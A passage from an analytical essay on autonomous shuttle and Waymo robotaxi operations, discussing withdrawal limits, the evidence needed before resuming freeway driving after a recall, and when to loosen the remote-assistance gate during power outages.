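The limits should specify the road type or condition to withdraw from, who can order the withdrawal, and how quickly it must take effect. They should also cover excess caution. For example, the operator could stop sending out shuttles when the wait for remote help exceeds one minute, well before it reaches 16 minutes. Anyone responsible for revenue will be under pressure to treat each event as an exception, so someone else should have the authority to suspend service.

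Before cars return to the road, engineers need evidence that the remedy works. Waymo began updating its cars on 16 June and resumed freeway driving nine days later, on 25 June. Its 13 spring entries fell on three dates within 38 days. At that rate, the old software would still have had about an even chance of going nine days without another such date. Showing at 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all would take about 38 days without one. Even that wait would not have prevented a recurrence, since the incidents in the November filing began on 1 October, more than three months after the cars returned. Engineers also need to test new layouts of cones, signs and police vehicles, not just the cases that led to the recall.

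### What should come before a looser gate

After the San Francisco outage, Waymo announced updates that would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". The queue supports this change, because a request in the illustrative outage holds a vehicle up for 17 minutes, including the wait, instead of 30 seconds. If the harm of a needless fallback rises in proportion, s goes from 1 to 34. The threshold for falling back then rises from 0.1% to about 3.3%, so a gate that is right for an ordinary day can be too cautious in an outage.

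Loosening the gate slightly would achieve little, though. To eliminate the backlog with the same staff, the vehicles would have to drive for 19.5 minutes between requests instead of 3, or make about 85% fewer requests per minute of driving. Before loosening the gate that much, the operator would need evidence that nearly all of these checks were unnecessary. Without it, the operator should make waiting less harmful, for example by having vehicles pull out of traffic before they send a request.

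The 7,000 dark signals that Waymo's cars crossed provide some initial evidence. Even if none of the crossings ended in a crash, they can only show that the crash rate is below about one in 2,300, which would still allow three crashes on another day like that one. In many of the crossings, the car also did not request help. The looser gate affects the crossings where it did, which were probably harder.

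The most relevant evidence is how remote staff answered past requests. If they had approved the car's plan in all 3,000 cases, engineers could be 95% confident that staff would change fewer than one plan in 1,000. But staff who approve nearly everything may stop looking carefully, so other reviewers should check a sample without time pressure and without seeing the original answer. For every case in which staff did change the plan, engineers should replay the case under the new rule to find out what the car would have done without them.

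They also need to test situations that an outage makes more common. According to Waymo's post, police had to direct traffic by hand at some junctions during the power cut. A car that crosses more decisively during an outage could be more likely to miss an officer's instruction. The crash in May shows what can go wrong when a car moves off because a junction looks clear, though there is no sign that the outage update contributed to it. The shuttle's operator could begin by removing the request for help only at small junctions where the power company has confirmed an outage and nobody is standing in the road. Vehicles would still request help at all other junctions, and the operator would restore the old rule everywhere if a review found a crossing that a person should have stopped.
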